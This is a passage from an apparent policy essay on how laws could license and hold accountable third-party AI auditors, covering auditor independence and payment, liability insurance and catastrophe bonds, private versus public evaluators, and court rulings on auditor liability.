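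A credential is more valuable when readers can't check an audit's evidence, because they have to trust the auditor. But that secrecy also makes the credential harder to police, because a licensing board can't discipline an auditor for a bad judgment if it can't read what the auditor read. A law that licensed AI auditors would therefore need to give the board, or a second auditor, confidential access to the full report and the evidence behind it.

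Cotra would rather have evaluators publish as much evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. If that worked, a license would matter less. It has partly worked for some METR reports, but the November assessment shows that much can be missing even when the evaluator wants to publish.

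### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies give it access and computing credits, and METR still depends on companies to grant that access.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses several choices that an evaluator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to make. METR offered the companies in that pilot a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and most of these choices are easy to defend individually.

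The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded but has the same problem. It can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

Most private evaluators are more exposed than either of these. Many are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns. Groves and colleagues do not count an assessor as "third-party" if it has a contract with the company under review, so by their definition most of the outside audits in current AI laws are "second-party".

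The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from an experiment on pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran with the regulator in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, factories had to hire approved private auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

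For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other experts repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

Auditors in both groups had to meet the same official qualifications, so the reform did not depend on a harder exam. But it combined several changes, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than the danger of an AI model. Still, the reform is a strong reason to think that a legislature with limited political capital should change how auditors are assigned and paid before it introduces an exam.

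### Insurers as the judges of risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI both published, proposes to solve the conflict of interest by legally requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly calls a model safe has to pay for the damage, while an auditor that makes the same mistake may lose only a client or some of its reputation.

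Insurers also have reasons to make their customers safer. The Institute for Law and AI explains that an insurer that reduces risk can attract more customers with lower premiums, and that once it has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from any accidents it prevents. Car insurers offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving. An AI insurer might similarly offer lower premiums to developers that test their models thoroughly, and hire its own auditors to confirm that the tests took place.

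Insurers' first difficulty is a lack of information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. A careless company may therefore pay the same premium as a careful one. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Insurers would need competent auditors as much as regulators do, so mandatory insurance might increase demand for a license rather than replace it.

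Insurance also covers only part of the largest losses. If a law required $1 billion of coverage and a catastrophe cost $20 billion, the insurer would pay only 5% of the loss. The insurer would have good reason to prevent the catastrophe but almost none to reduce the damage from $20 billion to $2 billion.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds. A separate legal entity would hold investors' cash in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, they would lose some or all of their money. Regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount of these bonds to get a license. The interest rate would also give the public an estimate of the danger. But the investors would know no more than insurers do, and no bond could compensate anyone for a disaster that destroyed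 the financial system.

### Licensed regulators or public evaluators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", which, as AI Frontiers describes them, would go further than licensing auditors. Government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these competing regulators. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision.

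The holder of such a license would design many of the rules and check compliance, somewhat as if California let private firms write the building code. The advantage is flexibility, which is also King's argument for the licensed IVOs in the federal FRONTIER Act. Connecticut has started a smaller pilot with up to five approved IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

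The proposal works best where government can measure the outcome. A transport ministry can count road deaths and revoke the license of a private regulator whose roads are dangerous. No ministry can measure whether the chance of losing control of an AI system has fallen from 2% to 1%. A ministry overseeing AI would have to judge the private regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

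Advocates of the model accept a version of this limit. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive market in which companies opt in to verification to earn a trusted signal. But Fathom wants participation to be mandatory for catastrophic risks, and concedes that competition fits the voluntary part of the system more naturally. A company that volunteers for verification to impress its customers has a reason to choose a respected verifier, while a company required by law to buy verification may just want the cheapest or most lenient one.

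Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* for government evaluators. They compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft safety, financial reports and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive, all of which are true of frontier AI.

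Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in tests that require access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private auditors could handle governance and security audits, along with tests that need only ordinary access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, compared with the 36 in the European Commission's evaluation unit. The study shows how governments have divided the work, but it does not measure how effective the systems were, so it cannot show which division is safest.

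Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK AI Security Institute has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and that its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. This partly answers the usual objection that governments can't attract the right people.

Public evaluators would still need a legal right of access, which the institute lacks. They may also have conflicts of interest. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals has a reason to overlook problems, as an English council may when it inspects its own building. Public employment doesn't guarantee careful work either, since Japan's public checkers missed forged calculations just as its private ones did.

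If governments did the most dangerous tests themselves, they could set skill requirements through ordinary hiring. A license for private auditors would then matter mainly for compliance audits, where the knowledge is more settled and an exam would be more useful.

### Who answers for a bad audit

An architect who seals defective plans can lose their license and be sued, sometimes by people who never hired them. In *Beacon Residential Community Association v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), owners in a 595-unit San Francisco condominium development alleged that design defects made their homes unbearably hot at times. The California Supreme Court let them sue, holding that the principal architects on a residential project owe a duty of care to future buyers, even if the architects do not control the construction.

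The same court has been much more lenient with financial auditors. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had relied on a favorable audit of a computer company that later failed. The court ruled that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. It reasoned that the client controls its own accounts while the auditor only gives an opinion on them, and that auditors could otherwise face liability far out of proportion to their fault. People the auditor specifically intended to influence could still sue over careless false statements.

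An AI auditor's position looks more like a financial auditor's, because the developer builds the model and decides whether to release it. But *Bily* concerned lost money, and a dangerous model could injure or kill people. Courts are more willing to let strangers sue over physical harm than over financial loss. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval, allegedly without testing them properly.

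Suppose an auditor reports that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks, and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital. An injured patient would have to show that the auditor owed patients a duty of care, fell below accepted practice and could have prevented the attack. The last point might be the hardest to prove, since the developer could have ignored a warning from the auditor. An architect's badly designed beam, by contrast, can bring down a roof even if no one else makes a mistake.

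A license could help someone suing an AI auditor establish what accepted practice is. If a licensing board required auditors to test a model with its safeguards switched off, for example, a court could ask whether the auditor had done so. Without such rules, each side would bring its own experts to argue about what a reasonable AI auditor does.

Existing and proposed AI laws do little to make auditors liable. The Illinois Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would make licensed IVOs immune from most claims over catastrophes.

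Without a limit on liability, an auditor that charged $1 million and faced even a one in 1,000 chance of owing $1 billion would have an expected liability equal to its whole fee. But a legislature could cap the liability instead of abolishing it. A cap of 20 times the fee would put $20 million at risk on that audit, enough to frighten most evaluators, and the money would go to the victims. The law would also need to set a minimum cap, because a multiple of the fee would be zero for an auditor that works for free, as METR does.
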